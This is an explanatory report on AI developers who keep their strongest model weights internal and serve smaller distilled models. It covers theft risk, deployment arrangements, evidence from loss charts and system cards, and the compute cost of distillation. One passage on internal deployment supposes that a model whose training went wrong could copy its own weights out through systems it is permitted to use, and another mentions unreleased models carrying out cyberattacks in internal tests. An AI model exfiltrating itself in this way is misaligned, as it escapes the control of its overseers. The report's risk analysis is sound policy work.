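# Serving smaller distilled models while keeping the strongest AI weights internal

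## What it means to serve one model and keep a stronger one inside

Some companies that build large AI models reserve their best one for their own engineers and researchers and offer the public a smaller model, often trained to imitate the larger one. The smaller model costs less to run for each customer request. If the larger model never leaves the company's own systems, there are fewer places from which someone could steal it. How much protection this gives depends on what a thief would take and how a model reaches its customers.

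### Weights and copies

A large language model consists of a fairly small program and a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and almost everything the model can do depends on their values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose Chinese developer describes it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token (a word or a fragment of one) passes through only part of the network. Computing a token uses about 49 billion weights, the active parameters, but the developer has to store all 1.6 trillion, the total parameters. At half a byte to one byte per weight, the model takes up 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

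Weights cost far more to produce than to use. The US policy research organization RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computing hardware and the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought that an attacker might infer it from them. The developer can't control how a stolen model is used. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the new holder can train away the model's safety measures and use it without the developer's safeguards.

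The developer also cannot get a stolen copy back. It can close a customer's account, but it cannot delete a file on someone else's disk or stop that person from duplicating it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the deliberate publication of weights as irreversible, and theft is irreversible too. RAND counted at least one such leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, extends the point to models that nobody outside the developer uses. Taking a model offline ends misuse by customers, and halting internal use ends misuse by staff, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

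Customers of a served model send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back, but they never receive the model's weights. The weights must be loaded into the memory of every group of machines that does inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) documents one such group of 12 machines, each with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A popular service needs many groups, so its developer uses whatever suitable hardware it can get. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains and runs them on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and its announcement of a computing deal with Amazon describes Claude as available on all three of the largest cloud platforms.

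Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, contrast serving a model with training it. During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. During serving, fixed copies sit for long periods in the memory of rented machines, where the cloud company controls the hardware and other tenants may share the network. Customers also expect the service to be online at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far a developer can isolate the model.

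### Teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and justified it on the grounds that a large model is good at extracting patterns from data while a small one is cheaper to run for many users. Ordinary training data give only the right answer to each question, whereas a trained teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In their example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student that learns to match these probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalizes. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and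 a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74.

For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens. A developer can also have the teacher write whole texts and train the student on them. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, but it need not be. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them as teachers for the single model it released. Distillation passes on the teacher's behavior imperfectly, and the student always has its own weights, so someone who steals them does not get the teacher's weights.

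### Four arrangements

A developer can hold back its strongest model in several ways, and they differ greatly in what they do for the weights.

| Arrangement | What the general public can use | Are the strongest weights on machines that serve outsiders? | Who outside can collect the strongest model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of an unreleased teacher | The student | No | Nobody |
| Release lag | Today's model, while its successor is in internal use | Not until release | Nobody until release |
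| Restricted release | A weaker model | Yes, for a chosen group | The chosen group |
| Same weights with filters | The strongest weights, behind filters | Yes | Anyone, where the filters allow it |

Only the first is the full pattern, in which the developer never releases the teacher and the public model learned from the teacher. Either part can occur without the other. Withholding the teacher protects its weights. Distillation determines how good the public model is for its price, but some of the teacher's abilities can also get out through it. A developer that withheld one model and sold a smaller one trained independently of it would protect the withheld weights just as well, without exposing that model's abilities through distillation.

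Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is both keeping a stronger model internal and distilling it into the model it serves. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily inside the company for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 could serve as a teacher if other models were trained on the data it generates, but Axios did not report that any public model had been.

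A release lag, the time between a model's first internal use and its public release, gives the same protection temporarily. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. On release day, the developer copies the weights to the serving machines, and rivals can start collecting outputs. The lag still helps the developer, because by then it may have a better model inside, and a thief who succeeds after the release gets the older one.

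In a restricted release, the developer gives only selected outside users access to the strongest model. Serving fewer users takes fewer machines, and the developer can vet and monitor a small group more closely than the public. But the weights then sit on systems that outsiders can reach, and the selected users see the strongest model's actual outputs.

Two versions of a model can have different names but the same weights, so the last arrangement is easy to mistake for the full pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 presents Mythos 5 as the version for vetted partners and Fable 5 as the version for general use, and states that both have the same underlying weights. The difference is a set of classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier triggers, an older model answers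 instead. The classifiers restrict what customers can get, but they don't protect the weights. Anyone who copies the weights from a machine that serves Fable 5 has also copied Mythos 5. For the same reason, limiting Mythos 5 to partners did not reduce the number of places that held its weights. Some of the classifiers also detect distillation attempts, so they may protect the outputs to a degree.

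### The argument for keeping the strongest weights inside

The security argument rests on three premises, each of which can turn out false for a particular developer.

Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights gives attackers fewer ways to steal them. RAND names five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, the public API, and installations run by other organizations on their own premises. A model kept internal never enters the last two. RAND also treats gathering all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, and warns that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defense. Keeping a model internal doesn't reduce the number of copies if internal use spreads the weights as widely as public service would. A company whose staff and automated agents use the internal model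 all day needs a sizeable set of machines to run it, and may rent them from the same cloud providers. A comparison of plans should therefore count the machines, sites and outside operators that hold the weights under each. Some of the 38 attack methods RAND lists, such as bribing an employee, depend little on that count.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, distinguishes distillation that a developer carries out or permits, for instance to make a smaller version of its flagship, from adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. When a rival does this against the developer's terms, it is called unauthorized distillation. The rival needs only ordinary customer access. As the legal research group LawAI observes, the model remains a black box to the distiller, who never downloads any weights, so securing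 the weights does not prevent distillation. Keeping the strongest model internal does prevent rivals from training on its outputs. They may still recover some of its ability by training on the outputs of the smaller model distilled from it, and researchers can test how much.

The cheaper model is good enough to sell. DeepSeek's two public V4 models give a rough idea of how size affects performance. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and V4-Pro has 49 billion. With more computing time to reason, V4-Flash achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks, but it did worse on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. A developer whose customers mostly want help with reasoning tasks can keep its larger model internal and lose little revenue, but one whose customers pay for the hardest tasks will lose those customers to any competitor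 that sells its best model.

### The argument against

The opposing argument is that the internal model attracts more determined thieves, works closer to sensitive systems and gets less outside scrutiny.

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, calls internal systems a prime target for theft because they may be well ahead of anything public in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Withholding a model also makes it more attractive to steal, because a rival can already pay to use most of what a served model does, while theft may be the only way to use one that is not for sale. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would widen the gap and make internal models more attractive still. But they judge that an internal model would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a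 served one, and possibly harder. So this part of the objection, that more capable attackers will try and that a successful theft will do more harm, does not refute the premise about copies.

The model also has more power inside the company. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes three features of internal deployment: weaker safeguards than public versions have, access to company resources, and use on especially sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists such work, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Staff may also have helpful-only versions, which developers train to comply with any request. These conditions create routes to the weights that public API customers don't have. A dishonest employee could use the model to get past the company's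 defenses, or the model itself, if its training has gone wrong, could copy its weights out through systems it has permission to use. Developers also use released models for such work, so these routes exist whether or not a model is withheld. Withholding the most capable model adds danger because it has these routes, perhaps for its whole working life, before anyone outside the company has tested it.

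Lack of outside scrutiny is the objection most specific to the full pattern. Many developers' safety policies place their main tests just before public release. METR argues that this is too late to catch harm that arises during internal use, and a model that is never released may not go through those tests at all. Without a release, the model also isn't exposed to the customers, independent researchers and hostile testers who find faults that the developer's own staff overlooked. A developer can partly compensate by testing the model before internal use begins and by inviting in outside evaluators. It has some reason to say little in public, since METR grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. But the same secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether the developer guards the model as well as it says.

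## How common the arrangement is

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published evidence that they hold models stronger than any they sell. There is much less evidence that they use those models to train the ones they sell. Outsiders know little about what models most other developers keep internal.

To place a developer among the four arrangements, an outsider has to find out whether a stronger internal model exists, how long the developer uses a model before releasing it, and whether the public model was distilled from one kept internal. Evidence that a stronger model exists doesn't show that the public one was distilled from it, though people often treat it that way. The developer may have only just finished the stronger model, built it for a narrow purpose, or trained its public models without it. Timing also rules out some pairings, since a model trained in November can't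 have been used to train one that customers already had in September, unless the developer used an unfinished version.

### How outsiders find out

The best evidence that an internal model exists comes from its developer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition disclosed two unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Product launches can be just as informative. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, its own chart ranked the model below Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Six weeks later, Anthropic again stated, in the system card for Opus 4.8, that the model it was selling did not surpass its most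 capable one.

Some models become known in other ways, through leaks, research results or accidents. A data leak revealed Mythos in March 2026, while Anthropic was still testing it. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which the company called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude, and to the hundreds of mathematics problems that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve. SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model carried out one of the three cyberattacks that Anthropic's models committed during internal tests.

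A developer that says nothing may still have a stronger model. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company more concerned about informing competitors will keep such information private.

The best evidence that a public model was distilled from another is a technical report that names both teacher and student. Most published descriptions of training data are too vague to show this. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but does not identify those models. They could be stronger or weaker than the model they helped train, and they may or may not have been released.

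Similar behavior in a company's large and small models is weak evidence that one was distilled from another, since they may have had similar training. Anthropic put four of its released models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2, through the later stages of training in the same batch. Similarities among them could come from that shared process, even if none of the four was distilled from another.

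### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to July 15, is the most detailed public account of a model that its developer uses heavily but does not plan to release. It describes two models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for internal work.

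The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to two results that seem to conflict. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But on Anthropic's capability index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one number, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with roughly a month of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the index score has wide error bars and that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests.

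Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to train an internal tool in the general skills that many benchmarks reward. He thinks the model is several releases ahead for the company's own purposes. The research test is too weak to support that conclusion, though. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable model it had ever trained, so the test either measures something narrower than overall capability or is quite noisy. Model 2 is clearly better at some of the work Anthropic does, but the two scores don't establish a large general lead. Anthropic itself judged the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also warned that its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability, so the true gap could be larger than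 the scores suggest.

It is also unclear why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may specialize in internal tasks or be too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may fear a release would speed up its rivals. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. If so, unreleased models are a normal by-product of development, and having one does not show that a company has a policy of keeping its best model from the public.

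Model 2 generates training data, but the published descriptions of its use don't show whether this includes distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate finished answers. The data could instead be practice problems, test environments or grades for another model's work.

### The unreleased models on the loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic published more systematic evidence at the end of 2026. On November 22, Pachocki released a chart of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same kind of chart for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both charts include models that the public can't use.

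Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a set of texts, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

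loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

Anthropic's chart ends with three points marked as internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives the values, along with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

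| Anthropic model | Status in early December 2026 | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Released | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

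The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It is also more than an experiment. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) notes that the lowest point on the curve is the most capable model Anthropic has deployed internally. Fable 5 came out in June and, according to 凤凰网, Fable 5.2 came out in September. At the pace of improvement between those two releases, a gain of 6.9 points would take a little over two months.

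The unreleased August model scored slightly above Fable 5.1, which came out the same month, but Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it. An unreleased model is therefore not always stronger than the public version.

Anthropic's chart doesn't name the three models, so outsiders can't be sure whether Model 2 is among them. It probably isn't the August model, judging by the scores. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scored 169.9. A lead of 1.5 points would put Model 2 at about 171.4, well short of the August model's 175.8. But Model 2's score was imprecise, and Anthropic may have recalibrated the index between the two publications.

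OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of texts from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) describe the chart as showing 13 models and a hollow square for the internal one. According to 凤凰网, the internal model's loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI sells. By Raschka's formula, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token is about 46.7% for the public model and 48.1% for the internal one. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster than before. At that rate, the internal model is a little over two months ahead of the public one.

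These estimates measure how far apart the models are but don't indicate a release date. They also can't be used to compare the companies, because each company measured loss on its own texts.

Pretraining loss is also a weaker guide to a finished model's abilities than the smooth curves suggest. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This can greatly raise a model's abilities while barely changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan's best example comes from OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The hollow square therefore shows that OpenAI has a better-pretrained model, but not how good that model is at useful work, and Anthropic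 had no index score for it. The evidence for a stronger internal model is firmer at Anthropic, which published both numbers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises two further doubts about the OpenAI chart. OpenAI concedes that its set of held-out texts is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. Both doubts concern the size of the gap, not whether OpenAI has an unreleased model.

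### Release lags

Mythos Preview is the best-dated recent case of a model that a company used internally before outsiders could. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, states that Anthropic deployed an early version internally on February 24, 2026. The length of the release lag depends on which event counts as its end. Anthropic published the system card and gave chosen partners access six weeks later, on April 7, but the general public still could not use the model. The public got a model of that class on June 9, fifteen weeks after the internal deployment, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5 was a new model, not a renamed Mythos Preview, so by a strict definition the lag for Mythos Preview never ended.

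OpenAI used GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it, so long lags are not new. Two cases don't establish a trend, and the reasons for a lag can change from one model to the next. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could also slow future releases, which would lengthen the time that the company has a stronger model than its customers do.

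Until a developer releases a model or rules out releasing it, outsiders can't tell a long delay from a decision to keep it internal permanently. Anthropic's internal model from August had gone at least three months without a release by early December. The company may have been preparing it for customers, may have dropped it for a better one, or may never have meant to sell it. Model 2 is a clearer case because Anthropic said it did not "currently" have plans to release it, though that wording leaves open a later release.

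The starting date of a lag is just as open to dispute. An early version may differ a good deal from the one customers get, and a developer can count from the first experiment by a few researchers or from the day the whole staff gets access. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan supports a waiting period, first suggested by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, between the end of a model's training and its first use in AI research. By delaying internal use, such a rule would shorten the measured lag without bringing the public release any closer. For the security of weights, the time from the end of training to release is more useful, because a thief can copy a model even while it sits idle.

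### Documented teachers

The clearest case of a public model that learned from an unreleased one is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta disclosed the arrangement itself and nobody had to infer it from a gap in benchmark scores. In April 2025, Meta released Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and announced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The announcement named Behemoth as Maverick's teacher. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and Maverick had 17 billion.

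In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough over earlier models. Protecting the teacher does not seem to have been the reason, since Meta also published Maverick's weights for anyone to download, which a company mainly worried about theft and copying would be unlikely to do. The full pattern can therefore arise without a security policy, when a large model is useful for training smaller ones but not enough of an improvement to release.

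Distillation is ordinary even when the teacher is also on sale, as Google's Flash models show. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes Gemini 1.5 Flash as distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that customers could also pay to use, so the distillation did not mean that Google was hiding the teacher. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes distillation as the method for models of Flash size and smaller.

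The third well-known case, Claude 3.5 Opus, rests on a disputed report. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release the model later that year, but it did not. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and used it to generate synthetic data and improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the report is true, this is a full example of the arrangement, adopted for commercial reasons, since the smaller model gave customers most of the benefit and cost less to run. But in January 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, so his denial may not cover both. Still, a direct denial from the CEO outweighs an account from unnamed sources, so Claude 3.5 Opus should not count as an established example.

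Chinese developers have documented distillation in more detail than most, often with public teacher models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a large reasoning model, together with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Later that year Alibaba used larger Qwen3 models to teach smaller ones and published the weights of both. DeepSeek's V4 is a partial exception, since its teachers were narrow specialists, intermediate models whose skills the company wanted to combine in one public model. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek kept back a stronger general model, but published weights can't rule that out, because a company can release one model and keep a better one internal.

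The current position is harder to establish for Google, Meta and xAI. At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz was still calling on Google and other leading developers to publish loss measurements as OpenAI had done. Kaplan answered for Anthropic four days later and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Without it, outsiders can compare the models these companies sell but can't tell how far ahead their internal ones are. Meta was open about Behemoth in 2025, but that is little evidence of what it holds now. The lack of disclosure also doesn't show that these companies have nothing stronger internally.

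### Two names, one set of weights

The most instructive counterexample is Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights but look from outside like a smaller public model and a stronger one kept for partners. In Anthropic's system card, Fable 5's scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 except where its classifiers trigger, when they fall to about the level of the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, so the reported scores show a wide gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 there.

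A difference in benchmark scores alone can't show that a company is holding back a better set of weights, because filters can also cause one. The comparison has to include subjects the filters don't affect. If two versions perform equally well at ordinary coding and differ sharply only in cybersecurity and biology, filters are the likelier explanation. If one is better at nearly everything, the weights probably differ, though more computing time per answer could produce the same result. The developer's own statement is stronger evidence than these comparisons.

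Anthropic kept the paired names for the next generation, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The statement about shared weights applies to version 5, so an outsider should look for a new statement before assuming that a later pair also shares weights.

### Whether more models will stay inside

Reporting from November 2026 suggests that some people in the industry want the arrangement to become permanent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Sources described a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all. One idea was to keep the strongest systems inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for areas such as enterprise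 work, science and mathematics.

The sources were anonymous employees who called the unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. The published measurements show a less dramatic gap of about two months at each company's recent pace. Both descriptions could be true, since two months brought a great deal of progress in late 2026, and the employees may have been thinking of dangers that neither loss nor a benchmark index captures. Mills reports only a debate, and neither company announced that it would stop releasing its best models. Anthropic's spokesperson also rejected the assumption behind the proposal, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

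In a 2026 interview study of AI researchers, 20 participants addressed what companies would do with models capable of doing AI research. Half expected such models to stay internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant described a company keeping its strongest model internal and distilling a smaller one from it for the public. Twenty people are too few to measure opinion across the field, and researchers don't necessarily know what their employers will decide. The answers show that people in the field consider the arrangement a realistic possibility, but they don't show that any company has adopted it.

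Commercial pressure favors releasing the strongest models, because a model kept internal earns no money. Anthropic has so far released strong new models every few months, even while holding stronger ones. That record looks more like a rolling lag, in which public models keep improving but stay behind internal ones, than a fixed policy of never selling the best.

### Developer by developer

The confidence ratings below apply only to the arrangement named in the same row.

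| Developer and model | Arrangement | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal model of November 2026 | Stronger model in internal use; future release unknown | Loss and index scores published by Kaplan | High |
| Anthropic, Model 2 | Internal use only, including data generation | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | High; no evidence that it taught a public model |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Restricted release after about six weeks of internal use | System card and a third-party summary of it | High for the restriction, moderate for the length |
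| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Same weights with filters | System card | High |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus | Alleged teacher of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SemiAnalysis report, which Amodei contradicted | Low |
| OpenAI, internal model of November 2026 | Better-pretrained model, unreleased | Loss chart published by Pachocki | High that it exists, moderate that it is stronger in use |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Release lag of roughly six months | Account by Delaney and colleagues | High |
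| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Unreleased teacher of a public student | Meta's announcement | High for April 2025 |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | Student of a teacher also on sale | Google's technical report | High |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Teacher and students both public | DeepSeek's release of the weights | High |
| DeepSeek, V4 (2026) | Public student of several narrow specialists | DeepSeek's technical report | High; no evidence of a stronger general model |
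| Google, Meta and xAI, current internal models | Not established | Too little public information to compare internal and public models | None either way |

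## When a smaller served model pays

A developer that distills a smaller model pays once to make it and then saves a little computing on every token it serves. Whether the savings exceed the initial cost depends mainly on how many tokens customers use before a newer model replaces it. At the volumes the largest providers handle, the savings can cover that cost within days. This is enough reason to make the smaller model, but the developer could still sell the larger model it was distilled from alongside it.

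### What training and serving cost

Developers estimate computing costs by counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, a language model uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations. Training takes more, because the training program also has to work out how to change each weight to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, which brings the total to 6N per token. For D training tokens:

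training cost ≈ 6 × N × D

serving cost ≈ 2 × N for each token the model reads or writes

The formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, so they underestimate the compute needed for very long documents. They are still accurate enough to compare two models of very different sizes.

Suppose a teacher has 500 billion active parameters, and its developer wants a student with 50 billion, trained on 20 trillion tokens. These numbers are illustrative, but the teacher's size is realistic. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters.

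| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 6×10^24 operations |
| Running the teacher over the same tokens | 2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 2×10^25 operations |
| One-time cost | Sum of the two | 2.6×10^25 operations |
| Saving per served token | 2 × (500 billion − 50 billion) | 9×10^11 operations |
| Break-even | One-time cost ÷ saving per token | About 29 trillion tokens |

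More than three quarters of the one-time cost comes from running the teacher. A developer that saves the teacher's outputs and trains three students of this size on them can split that expense, and each student then breaks even after about 14 trillion tokens. The developer could also run the teacher on only part of the training data. Researchers have fitted a distillation scaling law that helps predict how this would affect the student's quality.

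The table leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher, which would be 6×10^25 operations on the same 20 trillion tokens. The developer has to train the teacher whether it serves the teacher or the student, so this compute doesn't affect the choice between them. It would matter to a developer deciding whether to build a teacher solely to distill it.

### How long 29 trillion tokens takes

In the most recent large figure, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on October 28, 2026 that Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through their APIs, up from 7 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). At the newer rate, processing 29 trillion tokens takes about 15 hours.

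In late 2025, Google reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, over four times its API traffic at the time. A break-even calculation should measure computing effort, which is what such totals mostly reflect according to The Decoder, a technology news site that objected that they show little about real usage. The bigger problem is that Google's totals combine models of several sizes, so no single student handles all of that traffic.

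Smaller providers may never recover the compute used to make a student. If customers use the student for three months before its successor arrives, it has to serve about 220 million tokens a minute, or 0.7% of Google's API traffic, to save as much compute as was used to make it. A company with a tenth of that volume would need two and a half years, and its customers would have moved to a better model long before then. By this count of operations, the company should serve the teacher or use a small model that someone else has published.

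### Memory, speed and batches

The cost of serving a model depends on memory as well as arithmetic. Computing a token uses only the model's active parameters, but the server must keep all the parameters in memory because the next token may need any of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token but has 1.6 trillion in total. At one byte per parameter, it needs 1.6 terabytes, which is more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes on a server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs. At half a byte per parameter, it fits and leaves about 0.3 terabytes for the intermediate results that the server stores for each open conversation.

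The chips also need time to read the weights. A 50-billion-parameter student might store each weight in one byte and use all its weights for every token. A GPU that reads 5 terabytes a second and performs 2×10^15 operations a second would need 10 milliseconds to read those weights, but only 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If it handled one request at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. If it processed 200 requests in a batch, it could read the weights once for all of them, and the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. The 2N formula is therefore a fair guide to cost only for services busy enough to fill such batches.

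A mixture-of-experts model needs much larger batches, because the tokens in a batch go to different experts and the chips read most of the total weights. For V4-Pro, the same calculation gives about 6,500 tokens per batch. Only a provider with heavy traffic can collect that many without making customers wait.

Shorter waiting time, or lower latency, is a separate reason to prefer a small model. A model writes its answer one token at a time and rereads its weights for each one. On the GPU above, the 500-billion-parameter teacher would need at least 100 milliseconds per token, even if the GPU had enough memory to hold it. The developer can bring this back to about 10 milliseconds by dividing the teacher among ten GPUs, but it then has to pay for all ten and move data between them. For live conversation or code completion, customers may prefer a fast student to a better but slower teacher.

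A developer with few customers can't fill batches for either model, so it pays mostly for idle machines. A student that needs fewer machines would save some of that money, but usually far too little to recover the student's one-time cost. In the example, that cost is about $18 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour and chips running at 40% of full speed. Renting an eight-GPU server for a year at the same price costs about $140,000, so the developer would have to rent about 130 fewer servers for a year to break even.

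### When the student needs more tokens

A student may use more tokens than the teacher for the same job because it reasons longer or retries after mistakes. If it needs three times as many, it uses 3×10^11 operations for work that would take the teacher one token and 10^12 operations. The saving per teacher token falls from 9×10^11 operations to 7×10^11. The student then breaks even after processing about 111 trillion tokens, for work that would have taken the teacher 37 trillion. At Google's API rate, that takes about 58 hours instead of 15.

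Tripling the tokens matters much more when the two models are closer in size. If the teacher is r times as large as the student, and the student needs k times as many tokens, then:

break-even = D × (3 + r) ÷ (r − k)

The result counts the tokens that the teacher would have needed. With D at 20 trillion:

| Size of teacher relative to student | Student needs the same number of tokens | Student needs three times as many |
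|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 29 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 4 times | 47 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 2 times | 100 trillion | Never |

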